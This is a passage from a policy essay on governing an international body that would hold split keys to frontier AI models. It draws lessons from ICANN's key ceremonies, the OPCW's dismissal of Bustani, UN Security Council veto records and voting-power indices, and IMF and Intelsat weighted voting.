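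This did not keep politics out. The American delegate complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Ukraine objected to one member, a Russian specialist in AI regulation, and abstained on the whole list. In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel's work (RAPSI, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026). The vote was only 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The fall from 117 votes doesn't measure confidence in the panel, since the draft also dealt with the UN's wider role in AI and came from Moscow. But it suggests that a panel of scientists can become the subject of diplomatic disputes within a year of its appointment.

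Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. Governments that dislike the UN panel's membership can ignore it because it only writes reports, but they could not ignore a board that decides whether their companies may release a model. It is hard to imagine the US or China leaving that decision to 40 independent experts. The UN's appointment procedure looks better suited to choosing auditors or custodians.

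### Choosing the custodians: the internet's root key

People have guarded a key of worldwide importance in public since 2010. The domain name system translates names, such as those in web addresses, into the numbers that computers use, and digital signatures let a computer check that the translation is genuine. Each signature depends on another above it, in a chain that ends at a single key, the root key-signing key. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, keeps copies of this key in two guarded facilities in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

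ICANN staff run the facilities, but they cannot use the key on their own. ICANN recruits 21 outsiders as "trusted community representatives", mostly engineers with long experience of running the internet. The standing design divides them as follows:

- Seven crypto officers for each facility, 14 in all. Each holds the physical key to a safe-deposit box at the facility, which contains a smartcard. Three of the seven cards activate the device that stores the signing key.
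- Seven recovery key shareholders. Each keeps a smartcard at home with a share of the key that encrypts the backups. Five of the seven could restore the root key if both facilities lost it.

ICANN began replacing the signing devices in 2024, so a drafter copying the details should use the current practice statement. That year it also generated a new root key, which was due to replace the old one in October 2026.

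Candidates apply publicly, and ICANN chooses among them for technical knowledge, reputation and geographical spread. It excludes people who work for the organisations that manage the root, originally ICANN itself, the company Verisign and the US Department of Commerce. Those chosen receive no salary. The first group, in 2010, included people from Benin, Brazil, China, Nepal, Russia and Sweden. The weak point is that ICANN selects the people meant to check it.

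A signing ceremony takes place about four times a year, alternating between the two sites. At least three crypto officers must attend. ICANN's staff divide the other roles, so that the person who can open the safe holding the signing devices cannot open the safe holding the cards. The group follows a published script, and a witness records the time of each step and logs any departure. Participants use a laptop with no hard disk and start it from software whose fingerprint they compare aloud with a published one. ICANN streams the ceremony live and publishes the video, the annotated script and the logs. An outside accounting firm examines the system every year, and ICANN publishes the firm's opinion.

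The ceremony produces enough signatures to last roughly three months. If the custodians refused to return, the signatures would run out and much of the internet would eventually stop resolving names, so they have a strong incentive to attend and very little discretion.

When a representative resigns, dies or takes a job that creates a conflict of interest, ICANN appoints another from its pool of applicants, who takes over the deposit box or the recovery card. If the key to a box is missing, a locksmith can drill the lock in front of the cameras. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher and one of the seven original recovery shareholders, died in 2021. Recovery needs only five of the seven shareholders, so it is still possible after a death like his.

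Replacing someone who holds a share of a key is harder. The body can re-split the same key among the new group, but if any six of the nine original shares can rebuild the key, six former custodians who kept theirs could still do so. The body therefore needs proof that departing custodians destroyed their shares, or it must periodically re-encrypt the model under a new key.

ICANN's key ceremonies were disrupted twice in 2020. In February a safe in California would not open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled it. In April the pandemic kept the crypto officers at home. Several of them posted their deposit-box keys to ICANN in tamper-evident bags and watched by video as staff opened the boxes, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three. This was a sensible improvisation, and it was all filmed, but it gave one organisation's staff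 access that the design had deliberately divided between separate people. An AI key-holding body needs a written procedure for custodians who cannot travel, because governments might close borders just when a key matters most.

### What changed when the US government let go

Until 2016, ICANN did this work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, whose officials authorised each change to the root zone before Verisign published it. The contract expired on 30 September 2016, after four US states had failed to block the handover in court. The key ceremonies continued in the same rooms with much the same script, but the power to discipline the organisation running them had passed to others.

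The government's approval step ended. ICANN moved the technical work to an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, and a committee of the affiliate's customers now monitors the service. Periodic reviews can recommend taking the work away from the affiliate. ICANN also created an "Empowered Community" of internet groups, including an advisory committee of governments, and gave it the power to reject ICANN's budget, remove individual directors and recall the whole board. In Grant and Keohane's terms, ICANN moved from answering to the government that delegated the work to answering to some of the people it affects.

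The strongest of these powers, recalling the board, has not yet been used. ICANN also remains a California non-profit, and both facilities are in the United States. In 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, wrote to ICANN urging it to block the sale of the registry for .org addresses to a private equity firm, and it did. The government of the country where a key-holding body is legally based would likewise have some power over it, whatever its charter provides, unless a treaty gave the body immunity.

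The IAEA's statute has a better rule on location than ICANN's practice. The agency must spread out the nuclear material it stores so that no one country or region holds a large concentration. The equivalent for key shares would be that no country hosts enough of them to meet the threshold, and preferably not enough to stop the others from meeting it. Governments can also put pressure on custodians' families, so custodians' nationality and residence matter as well as the location of the safes. The statute also forbids staff, defined to include guards, to take instructions from outside the agency. An equivalent clause for custodians should cover guards too.

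The analogy has limits. The root key signs a file that is already public, and ICANN's custodians never have to judge a disputed decision. A frontier model's key would be far more valuable to a government. Secrecy would also remove much of what makes ICANN's ceremony convincing, because outsiders could not watch everything.

### Auditing a body that keeps secrets

The authority could start by registering every decision before anyone acts on it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes such records for AI laboratories. Each record would state who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened next. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. The contents of a record could be kept secret, but never its existence, and anyone withholding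 a passage would have to give a reason and a date when the secrecy ends.

For a key-holding body, the register would include refusals, suspensions, rule changes, emergency measures and applications not decided by their deadline. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on each decision, so that responsibility for it isn't lost in a committee. This would be difficult for a board of governments, but the register could name the official who recommended the decision and list how each member voted, which would give outsiders someone to question.

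| Information | Public at once | Public later | Only the auditor and cleared overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a decision exists, its date, the result and each member's vote | Yes | | |
| Reasons | A summary | In full, when the secrecy period ends | |
| Safety test results | Pass or fail by type of danger | Details, once newer models make them harmless | Anything that would help build a weapon |
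| Emergency suspensions | Within a day, unless notice would help an attacker | The full record, after review | Live security details |
| Staff objections | How many, and how many changed the outcome | What they concerned | The names of those who objected |
| Trade secrets and the location of key shares | | | Permanently |

ICANN publishes the names of its representatives, which lets anyone look for conflicts of interest. But with a similar list of AI key custodians, an intelligence service would know whom to threaten. One compromise is to publish how many custodians each country has and release their names some years after they leave. Until then, outsiders would have to rely on the auditor to spot a custodian whose employer creates a conflict of interest.

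The outside auditor's most valuable job would be to compare the log of key uses, kept by the chips or signing devices, with the register of the board's authorisations. Any use without a matching authorisation is either a fault or a breach. If the signing scheme also identifies which custodians took part, the auditor knows whom to ask. The auditor would not have to judge whether the board chose well, and could publish the number of uses and the number of authorisations without revealing anything secret.

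The auditor's appointment must not depend on the director. The UN General Assembly elects the heads of three countries' national audit offices to its Board of Auditors for staggered six-year terms. A three-member audit panel might suit a key-holding body, with one auditor each from the United States and China and a third from elsewhere, because neither frontier state would trust the other's auditor alone. Each would also want assurance that the other couldn't use the panel to collect its secrets. The auditors could inspect the logs on the body's premises and take away only the agreed findings.

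Staff will usually know about a problem before the auditors do. In the scheme of Rosenbacke and colleagues, the person who challenges a decision does so before it takes effect, and their pay and promotion do not depend on its approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line may pull to stop the line without being punished. Staff of the key-holding body would need a route to the audit panel that bypasses the director. Under a useful rule in the UN's whistleblower policy, once an employee has shown a likely link between a complaint and a later penalty, the organisation has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the complaint. Outsiders, such as developers and affected countries, need a separate place to complain.

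The IAEA's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work, subject to their responsibilities to the agency. A charter that borrowed this wording could accidentally stop staff from reporting to the audit panel, so it should add that such a report never counts as a disclosure.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a register also needs consequences. A charter could require a special board meeting within days whenever the auditors find an unauthorised use of a key, and suspend the custodians involved until the meeting ends. The body should also publish how long it takes to decide and how many decisions changed after someone objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the second figure is the best indicator of whether anyone is in control. Counting only accidents would reward a board for refusing every request, just as the surgeon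 in their example keeps his death rate down by turning away the sick.

### Removing a director: the Bustani case

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997. The member states reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year early, for a second four-year term running to May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him out, accusing him of mismanaging the finances and taking ill-judged initiatives. Bustani and his supporters said the reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was building its case for war.

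José Bustani, director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), refused to resign. In March 2002 the United States sought a vote of no confidence in him in the OPCW's Executive Council and lost. It then secured a special session of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The motion needed two thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it won 87%. But its 48 supporters were fewer than half of the delegations that took part and about a third of the roughly 145 member states. The Associated Press found in 2005 that the American delegation had suggested it would withhold its dues, 22% of the budget, if he stayed.

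Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over a decision of its member states. The tribunal rejected this argument and ruled the dismissal unlawful in Judgment 2232, in July 2003. It reasoned that heads of international organisations have fixed terms to protect their independence, and that this protection would mean little if members could end a term whenever they liked. It held that members could remove a director early only in exceptional cases, such as grave misconduct, and only after a fair procedure before an impartial body. The tribunal awarded Bustani compensation based on his lost pay, and 50,000 euros in moral damages.

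Bustani did not get his job back. By the time of the judgment, an Argentine diplomat had held it for a year. The OPCW paid Bustani's compensation from funds contributed by all its members, including those that had voted for him, so the judgment cost the states behind his dismissal very little. Other directors can cite the principle the tribunal established, but the ruling came fifteen months after Bustani's dismissal, too late to protect him.

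The chemical weapons treaty gave the director-general a four-year term, renewable once, but had no rule for ending it early, so the majority made up one that suited it. Under Article VII of the IAEA's statute, the board appoints the director general for four years with the General Conference's approval, and the article doesn't cover dismissal either. Scher and colleagues do include a recall power, but in one sentence that sets no grounds, hearing or vote. Since their council acts by consensus, recall presumably requires both the United States and China to agree, so either could protect a director the other had good reason to remove. Reappointment after four years would also need both governments' support, which gives the director an incentive to avoid offending either, and perhaps to overlook violations by either.

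A charter could limit the director to a single term of perhaps six years and let the board seek removal only for serious misconduct, a proven breach of the charter or incapacity. A panel of independent judges would hear the case within, say, 60 days, before any removal took effect. During that time the director would be on paid leave and a deputy of a different nationality would act in their place.

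A reasonable objection to allowing dismissal only for misconduct is that it protects a director who is merely bad at the job. A director could panic and suspend a harmless model every month without committing misconduct, and remain in office for the rest of a six-year term. It seems better to let the board overturn individual suspensions and, by a large majority, temporarily limit the director's emergency powers than to let it dismiss the director without cause. The board could then correct bad decisions without making future directors afraid to displease its members.

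### Money and empty chairs

A removal clause would not have stopped the threat over dues. Under the IAEA's statute, a member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions, but that penalty comes too late for an organisation that has to pay its guards every month. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council's members pay the whole regular budget, so at first two governments would fund the inspectors who police them. If either stopped paying, the technical body would be in financial trouble within months.

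A key-holding body could be fairly cheap, since it needs custodians, testers and secure rooms but no data centres of its own. The founders could therefore plausibly pay several years' costs in advance into a reserve that no single member can freeze. Charging developers a fee per application would spread the cost, but the body would then depend on the companies it regulates and would earn more by approving models quickly.

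Governments can also capture a body by leaving its posts empty. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. If unlocking a model takes six of nine custodians, four empty posts would lock every model. The usual remedy is to let people stay on until a successor arrives, but then a state that likes the current director can block every successor. Limiting the extension to six months, then filling the post by lot from a list of candidates the members have already approved, would avoid this. Terms should also be staggered so that fewer than six custodians are replaced in any one year.

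### Signs of capture

Some patterns would look suspicious anywhere but are normal on this kind of board. Governments appoint board members to represent them, so a member that always votes with its capital is doing its job. The same loyalty in a custodian, an auditor or the director is a warning. Outsiders could watch for these signs using only the public register and the list of appointments:

- A seat reserved for the most advanced states never changes hands, although the ranking of AI developers has changed.
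- Posts attract one candidate each, or the winning candidates keep coming from the same ministry or company.
- Former custodians and auditors go to work for the developers whose models they handled.
- The director or an auditor leaves early, or a large member pays late, soon after a decision against that member.
- The number of decisions that change after an objection falls to zero and stays there.
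- Vacancies last longest in the posts that could embarrass a particular government.

None of these proves anything alone. Objections may stop changing decisions because the staff's recommendations have improved, and a national legislature may have caused a late payment. Several together, all favouring the same state, would be much harder to explain away. The audit panel could be required to report on them each year, since the board has little reason to investigate how its own members got their seats.

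## Giving the major powers a veto

Once governments have agreed on who sits on the board, they have to decide whether any single member can block its decisions. The United States and China would almost certainly ask for a veto, and they could point to the United Nations Security Council, where they already have one.

The Security Council has 15 members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. According to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, a resolution on anything except procedure needs nine votes in favour and fails if any permanent member votes against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but doesn't want to block it can abstain.

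### The bargain of 1945

Any member of the governing council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could block action. The United States never joined the League. At Yalta in February 1945, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed that only the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have this power.

Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) gives two main reasons for the veto in the UN Security Council. The strongest states would commit themselves only to a body that could not act against their will, and nobody thought those states should have to send their armed forces into an operation they opposed. Smaller states objected at the founding conference in San Francisco that the rule violated the equality of states and would make the power rankings of 1945 permanent. Tom Connally, a US senator, told them they could go home and say they had defeated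 the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up his copy of the draft, and the smaller states gave way.

### Why a frontier state would want the same

The argument for copying this rule begins with enforcement. A frontier state's models sit on servers in its territory, and the companies that built them have to obey its laws. If the board refused a key that the US government considered vital, the president could order the developer to train the next model on chips without locks, and the board could not stop it. The other members would conclude that the rules bind only weak states. A state with a veto could block such a decision instead of breaking the rules, and its inspectors, money and other models would stay in the scheme. On this view, most of the decisions lost to a veto are ones the body could not have enforced anyway.

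Fear of what the other members might do in its absence can also keep a veto holder participating. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council in a dispute over China's seat when North Korea invaded the South. Within days the Council called on UN members to help defend South Korea, a resolution the Soviet Union could have vetoed. The Soviet delegate came back in August, and Moscow never tried a long boycott again.

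Governments could found a body with no vetoes if they left out the frontier states, where the most advanced AI is developed. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI, according to an essay in IPS Journal. But a body without the frontier states would hold the keys to few of the most advanced models.

Aarne and Petrie raise one reason a major state might accept a board that could outvote it. A state that is unsure whether it will be in the lead may want the others to be able to restrain whichever state is. The argument is weaker because the leading states already know they are ahead, but a government that expects its rival to overtake it could still find it persuasive.

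### Two nuclear precedents

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand the technology to an international authority. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June. The authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

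Most of this came from an earlier report for the State Department. Baruch added punishment for violators, such as a state that seized one of the authority's plants, and insisted that no permanent member could use its veto to protect them. Permanent members would have kept the veto for everything else.

The Soviet Union had few friends in the UN at the time and would not give up the protection of its veto. It proposed banning atomic weapons first and leaving the veto in place. In December 1946 the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the Security Council resolution that would have approved the plan.

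The veto clause probably did not cause the plan to fail by itself. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors, and the plan let the United States keep its weapons until a late stage. But Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the earlier report, thought that the talk of punishment added nothing and made Soviet agreement very unlikely. The earlier report relied on warning, since other states would see a plant being seized and have time to respond before the state that seized it could build a bomb. That reasoning works less well for model keys, because other states would have no such time to respond if weights were stolen.

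NATO later considered sharing the weapons themselves. The multilateral force, which the United States promoted in the early 1960s, would have consisted of 25 ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. The participating allies would have owned and paid for the ships together. Each ship would have had sailors from at least three countries, so that no country could seize it. The main aim was to give West Germany a role in nuclear defence without a German bomb.

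An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew for about 18 months as a trial, and the sailors managed well enough. But the governments could not agree on who could order a launch. The United States insisted on a veto, and other major participants expected one too. Several governments could then have stopped the force from firing, while the United States could still have fired its own much larger arsenal without anyone's permission. Some Europeans hoped that Washington would eventually give up its veto, but Congress was very unlikely to allow that. In December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies, and the plan lapsed. NATO set up a committee to discuss nuclear policy instead.

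The mixed crews resemble the custodians of a split key, and sharing custody of the weapons proved easier than sharing the decision to fire them. Multiple vetoes would do less harm to a key-holding body than to a nuclear force, because a force that may never fire does little to deter an attack, while a model that stays locked does no damage. The allies' grievance could easily recur, though, because a frontier state might keep running its own locked models at home while vetoing everyone else's access.

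### The Council's record

Permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments from 1946 through 2025, according to Security Council Report. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18 (two votes, cast in private, are not officially attributed). Britain and France have not used their vetoes since 1989. Permanent members cast 47 vetoes from 2015 to 2024, more than the 36 cast in the previous 25 years.

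At least three more drafts fell by the end of October 2026, which brings the totals to at least 325 vetoes and 267 drafts:

- On 7 April, China and Russia vetoed a text encouraging states to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.
- On 17 September, they vetoed another year's work for the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members had voted in favour (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026).
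- On 30 October, Russia vetoed an American text backing Morocco's claim to Western Sahara.

In that last case, the American text would have closed the UN's 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in April 2027, and a Russian text would have extended it to October 2027. The Russian text then got three votes and also failed, so the mission's mandate ran out the next day, which neither draft had proposed (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

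The number of vetoes cast understates the veto's effect, because the threat of one is often enough to block a resolution. In May 2026 a draft on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz had 138 co-sponsors but never came to a vote, because China and Russia had objected (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). Diplomats call these pocket vetoes, and they leave little record.

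The Council still adopts resolutions, passing 14 in the first half of 2026 and 44 in 2025, though the 2025 total was the lowest since 1991. Only 57% of the 14 were unanimous, compared with 84% in the decade to 2023. Many of the resolutions it still passes renew existing missions, and it did not vote on Ukraine, Sudan or Myanmar in the first half of 2026.

Permanent members have used the veto to protect themselves and their friends. Russia vetoed a text deploring its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2025 the United States vetoed a call for a ceasefire in Gaza that the other 14 members supported, its sixth such veto in under two years, according to TRT World's *After US veto, Algeria warns UNSC risks 'third failure'*. The 2026 Iran veto is the most worrying for designers of a key-holding body because it removed the monitors. The American delegate claimed the veto was part of a wider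 effort against expert panels whose reports could implicate Council members or their partners. Russia's delegate replied that the draft had no legal basis, since Russia and China don't accept that the sanctions returned in 2025.

The same dispute has disrupted unrelated work. Members appoint the chairs of all the Council's sanctions committees as a single package, and China and Russia do not recognise the Iran committee, so by August 2026 every committee had gone more than half a year without a chair. A key-holding body could fail in the same way if its members had to agree on all its appointments together.

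### Measuring the inequality

Two standard indices measure how far a voting rule favours some members over others. Both usually treat an abstention as a no, so in these calculations a Security Council resolution passes when all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes.

The Banzhaf index counts how often a member's vote decides the result. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) applies it to the Council, and the count goes as follows:

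- Fifteen members who each vote yes or no can split in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways.
- The ten elected members can form 1,024 different groups of yes voters, of which 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 contain three or fewer. That leaves 848 splits that pass, or 2.6% of the total.
- A permanent member is decisive in all 848, since each would fail if it changed its vote.
- An elected member is decisive only when the permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways.
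- All the members together are decisive 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080 times, so each permanent member has 848/5,080, or 16.7% of the power, and each elected member 84/5,080, or 1.7%.

The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that members join a coalition one at a time in random order. A member's share of power is the probability that its arrival makes the coalition a winning one. For an elected member, this happens only if it arrives ninth, which has a probability of 1 in 15, and the eight before it are the five permanent members and three elected ones. Of the 3,003 possible groups of eight, 84 meet that condition, so each elected member's share is 84/3,003 ÷ 15, or 0.19%. The ten elected members together have 1.9%, and the five permanent members split the remaining 98.1% equally, with 19.6% each. *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) reaches nearly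 the same figures by another method.

A permanent member is therefore about ten times as powerful as an elected one by the Banzhaf index, and about a hundred times as powerful by the Shapley–Shubik index. The figures differ because the indices measure different things. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) describes the Banzhaf index as measuring influence over the result, and the Shapley–Shubik index as measuring a member's expected share of a fixed prize. The Banzhaf figure would be more relevant to a board that only judged whether a model was safe, but the Shapley–Shubik figure would be closer to the value of a veto if members also bargained over who gets access to the model.

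Neither index accounts for alliances, money or the subject of the vote. The Banzhaf count treats every split as equally likely, so the 2.6% does not predict how many resolutions will pass. Diplomats negotiate beforehand and seldom submit a draft they expect to fail. Treating abstentions as refusals is also misleading. In 2020 the Council adopted Resolution 2504 although France was the only permanent member in favour and the other four abstained (*Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*).

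Frontier states may overlook that giving every permanent member a veto makes each of them less likely to cast the deciding vote. If the other 14 members vote at random, a permanent member has the deciding vote in 848 of 16,384 possible cases, or about 5%. If nobody had a veto and nine votes were enough, it would have the deciding vote in 3,003 cases, or 18%. A veto guarantees that a state can block a proposal, but the other members' vetoes make it much harder to get anything approved. A government that mainly wants its own developers' models released has reason to be cautious about demanding a veto that its rival will also receive.

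### Who would hold the vetoes

The table applies the same arithmetic to the nine-member board used earlier, which needs six votes to pass a motion.

| Members with a veto | Splits that pass, out of 512 | Shapley–Shubik power of each veto holder | Power of each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 (25.4%) | – | 11.1% |
| Two | 64 (12.5%) | 36.1% | 4.0% |
| Three | 42 (8.2%) | 29.4% | 2.0% |
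| Five | 15 (2.9%) | 19.8% | 0.2% |

Giving vetoes to the Security Council's five permanent members would avoid an argument about who qualifies. This could happen automatically if the Council founded the body, and France has argued that frontier AI falls within the Council's remit (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). But three of the five are not frontier AI states. Russia could block the release of an American or Chinese model without having placed any comparable model under the authority's control. India and Brazil, which have sought permanent seats on the Council for decades, would see a list they already reject extended to a new technology.

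If only the United States and China had vetoes, the veto holders would be the states whose defection could wreck the scheme. The two rivals might agree to approve each other's models. On a two-member council that would be enough, but on the nine-member board they would still need four other votes, so any four of the other seven members could block a release that both states wanted.

The charter could instead give a veto to any state whose developers have trained a model above a fixed capability threshold. It would name no countries, and newcomers would know how to earn a veto. But governments would also have a reason to race to the threshold, and each new veto would make it harder for the board to reach decisions. A state that fell behind would fight to keep its veto, and the IAEA's dispute over which states count as "most advanced" would recur with higher stakes.

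Giving vetoes to the two current frontier states seems the least bad way to start, as long as states that reach the frontier later don't each get one too.

### Softer vetoes

Five small countries, including Switzerland and Singapore, proposed in 2012 that a permanent member should explain any veto to the whole UN membership. They withdrew the proposal under pressure from the permanent members. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262, which requires it to debate every veto within ten working days unless the Assembly is already meeting in emergency session on the subject. The United States, Britain and France were among the 83 co-sponsors.

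The resolution does not oblige a state that casts a veto to speak, but up to March 2026 every one had. The Assembly held 13 such debates by the end of 2025 and another, about Iran, on 1 October 2026. There is little sign that the debates deter vetoes. Vetoes stopped seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. The number fell in 2025, but vetoes stopped at least three drafts in 2026. The Assembly's president said at the October debate that the procedure "cannot substitute" for action by the Council (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

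Voluntary limits on the veto have done no better. France and Mexico's pledge not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity has 107 supporters, and 130 member states support a similar code of conduct. The only permanent members among them are France, which backs both, and Britain, which backs only the code, and neither had cast a veto for decades.

A key-holding body could let a frontier state's no vote block a motion only if the state gave written reasons that referred to the model's test results or the applicant's compliance. Overseers with security clearance could read any secret parts. Governments would still invent reasons, but the reasons would have to concern the model, and experts could check them.

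A new charter could give the veto an end date, which would avoid a problem at the UN. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, so each can block the abolition of its own veto. However, a state that expected to lose its protection might leave shortly before the end date. Each use of the veto could also expire after, say, 90 days, when the board could vote again without vetoes but with a threshold of seven votes out of nine. If each member's vote is treated as a coin toss, a proposal would eventually pass in 81 of the 512 possible splits, up from 64. Both frontier states are opposed in one of the extra 17. The body could hardly enforce that decision, so the second vote should also require the support of at least one of them. The length of the delay matters because holding back a competitor's model for a year could be worth as much as blocking it.

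One option is a veto that interested parties can't use. The UN Charter already requires parties to a dispute to abstain, but only in votes on settling disputes peacefully. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Members have rarely complied since 1960. The Charter doesn't define a "dispute" or a "party" to one, and permanent members have little interest in reminding each other of the rule. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention has a working alternative. Its members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block its own report.

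A key-holding body could define the interested party as the state where the developer is based, and have the secretariat leave that state's vote out of the count. This would matter little to the state for a first release, because models would be locked by default and its veto couldn't help its own developer. The exclusion would matter most for inspections, penalties and the withdrawal of a released model. It would not stop a state with frontier developers from vetoing a rival's model for commercial reasons. Excluding rivals as well would leave the decision to states without frontier developers, and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept that.

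The Security Council's record would look very different if blocking a draft took vetoes from two permanent members instead of one. Permanent members have cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts, so at most 56 drafts can have drawn more than one veto, and at least 208 (79%) were blocked by a single country. Under a two-veto rule, permanent members would have adapted by recruiting partners. China has cast all its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia, so those drafts would have failed under either rule.

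If the UN Security Council kept its nine-vote requirement but needed only four of its five permanent members to agree, the share of possible yes-no vote splits that pass would rise from 2.6% to 12.3%. Each permanent member would also have the deciding vote more often, about 17% of the time instead of 5%. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) uses another index and finds that this change would make power on the Council less concentrated, and that power would be slightly less concentrated still if there were six permanent members and five had to agree.

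Neither version works when only two states hold vetoes, because each would need the other to object too. The charter could let any board member second a frontier state's objection, but on the nine-member board that would change the outcome only in the two cases where a frontier state stands alone against the other eight members. The rule becomes useful when a third or fourth frontier state appears. The newcomer could join the group whose objections count, and the number of objections needed could rise to two so that the board would not gain another veto.

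Baruch tried to remove the veto from one subject, and a key-holding body could limit it to a few. A frontier state has the strongest claim to a veto over rule changes that would bind its developers, and over the first release of a model that might threaten it. Its claim to a veto over admitting members is much weaker. Of the 320 vetoes that *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) attributes to particular countries, 60 blocked applications to join the UN. The veto also should not cover the auditors' mandate, budget or selection, given what happened to the Iran panel. The simplest protection is to give the audit panel a permanent mandate in the charter, so that the board never has to renew it.

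## Voting weighted by money, population or both

Weighted voting can give a state a veto that the charter never mentions. If a decision needs 70% of the votes, any member with more than 30% can block it alone. Drafters may like this because they could give the two frontier states a veto without naming them, and a state whose share later fell to 30% or less would lose it. Whether that works depends on how votes are allocated and who can change the shares.

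### The IMF's 85% rule

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that have run short of foreign currency. Each member pays in a quota, which depends roughly on the size of its economy, and gets most of its votes in proportion to that quota. The United States had about 16% of the votes in October 2026, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*. The most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States is the only member that can block them alone.

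The Fund's original rules required 80% of the vote to change quotas. Members later raised the threshold to 85%, which let the United States keep its veto as its share fell below 20%. The Congressional Research Service, in *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), describes the falling share as an American choice that made room for new members and reduced the country's financial commitment while protecting its veto.

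China's economy grew from 3.6% of world output in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but it has only a little over 6% of the IMF's votes, according to DT Next's *The IMF files*. China's share can rise only if other members' shares fall, and those members can refuse. In 2023 the members followed an American proposal to raise every quota by the same proportion, which left voting shares unchanged.

Even that increase stalled. It cannot take effect until members with 85% of the quotas consent (IMF 2025). In April 2026 it still needed approval from the US Congress (Fitzgerald 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*). The previous increase, agreed in 2010, took six years.

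China's frustration over its share probably contributed to its decision to found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. China has 26.4% of the votes there. The bank's biggest decisions need 75%, so China can block them, much as the United States can at the IMF.

A state with a large share of the votes can have more than that share of the power. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the IMF's Board of Governors, cites calculations by Leech that American voting power is much greater than the US share of the votes. But that power falls steeply as the threshold rises, because more members can then block what the United States wants. A higher threshold makes it easier for a state to block decisions but harder to get the ones it wants passed, as vetoes do in the Security Council.

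Members can exert some of this influence without a vote. GZERO Media reports that the IMF cut back its work on climate and gender under pressure from the Trump administration, and that some member countries felt they had to avoid discussing climate change. The staff of a key-holding body would feel similar pressure from any member that could block the next budget.

### How Intelsat's largest member gave up its majority

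Intelsat, which ran the first global communications satellite system, is a more hopeful precedent. The United States had the technology and money to build the system alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, attributes the US decision to share control largely to the Cold War. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It kept the United Nations out of the negotiations, partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per state.

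The interim agreement of 1964 gave members votes according to their expected use of the satellites. The quotas are in the annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966):

- The United States had 61%.
- Fifteen European members together had 30.5%.
- Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%.

Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but only the annex's 61% fits the guaranteed majority described below.

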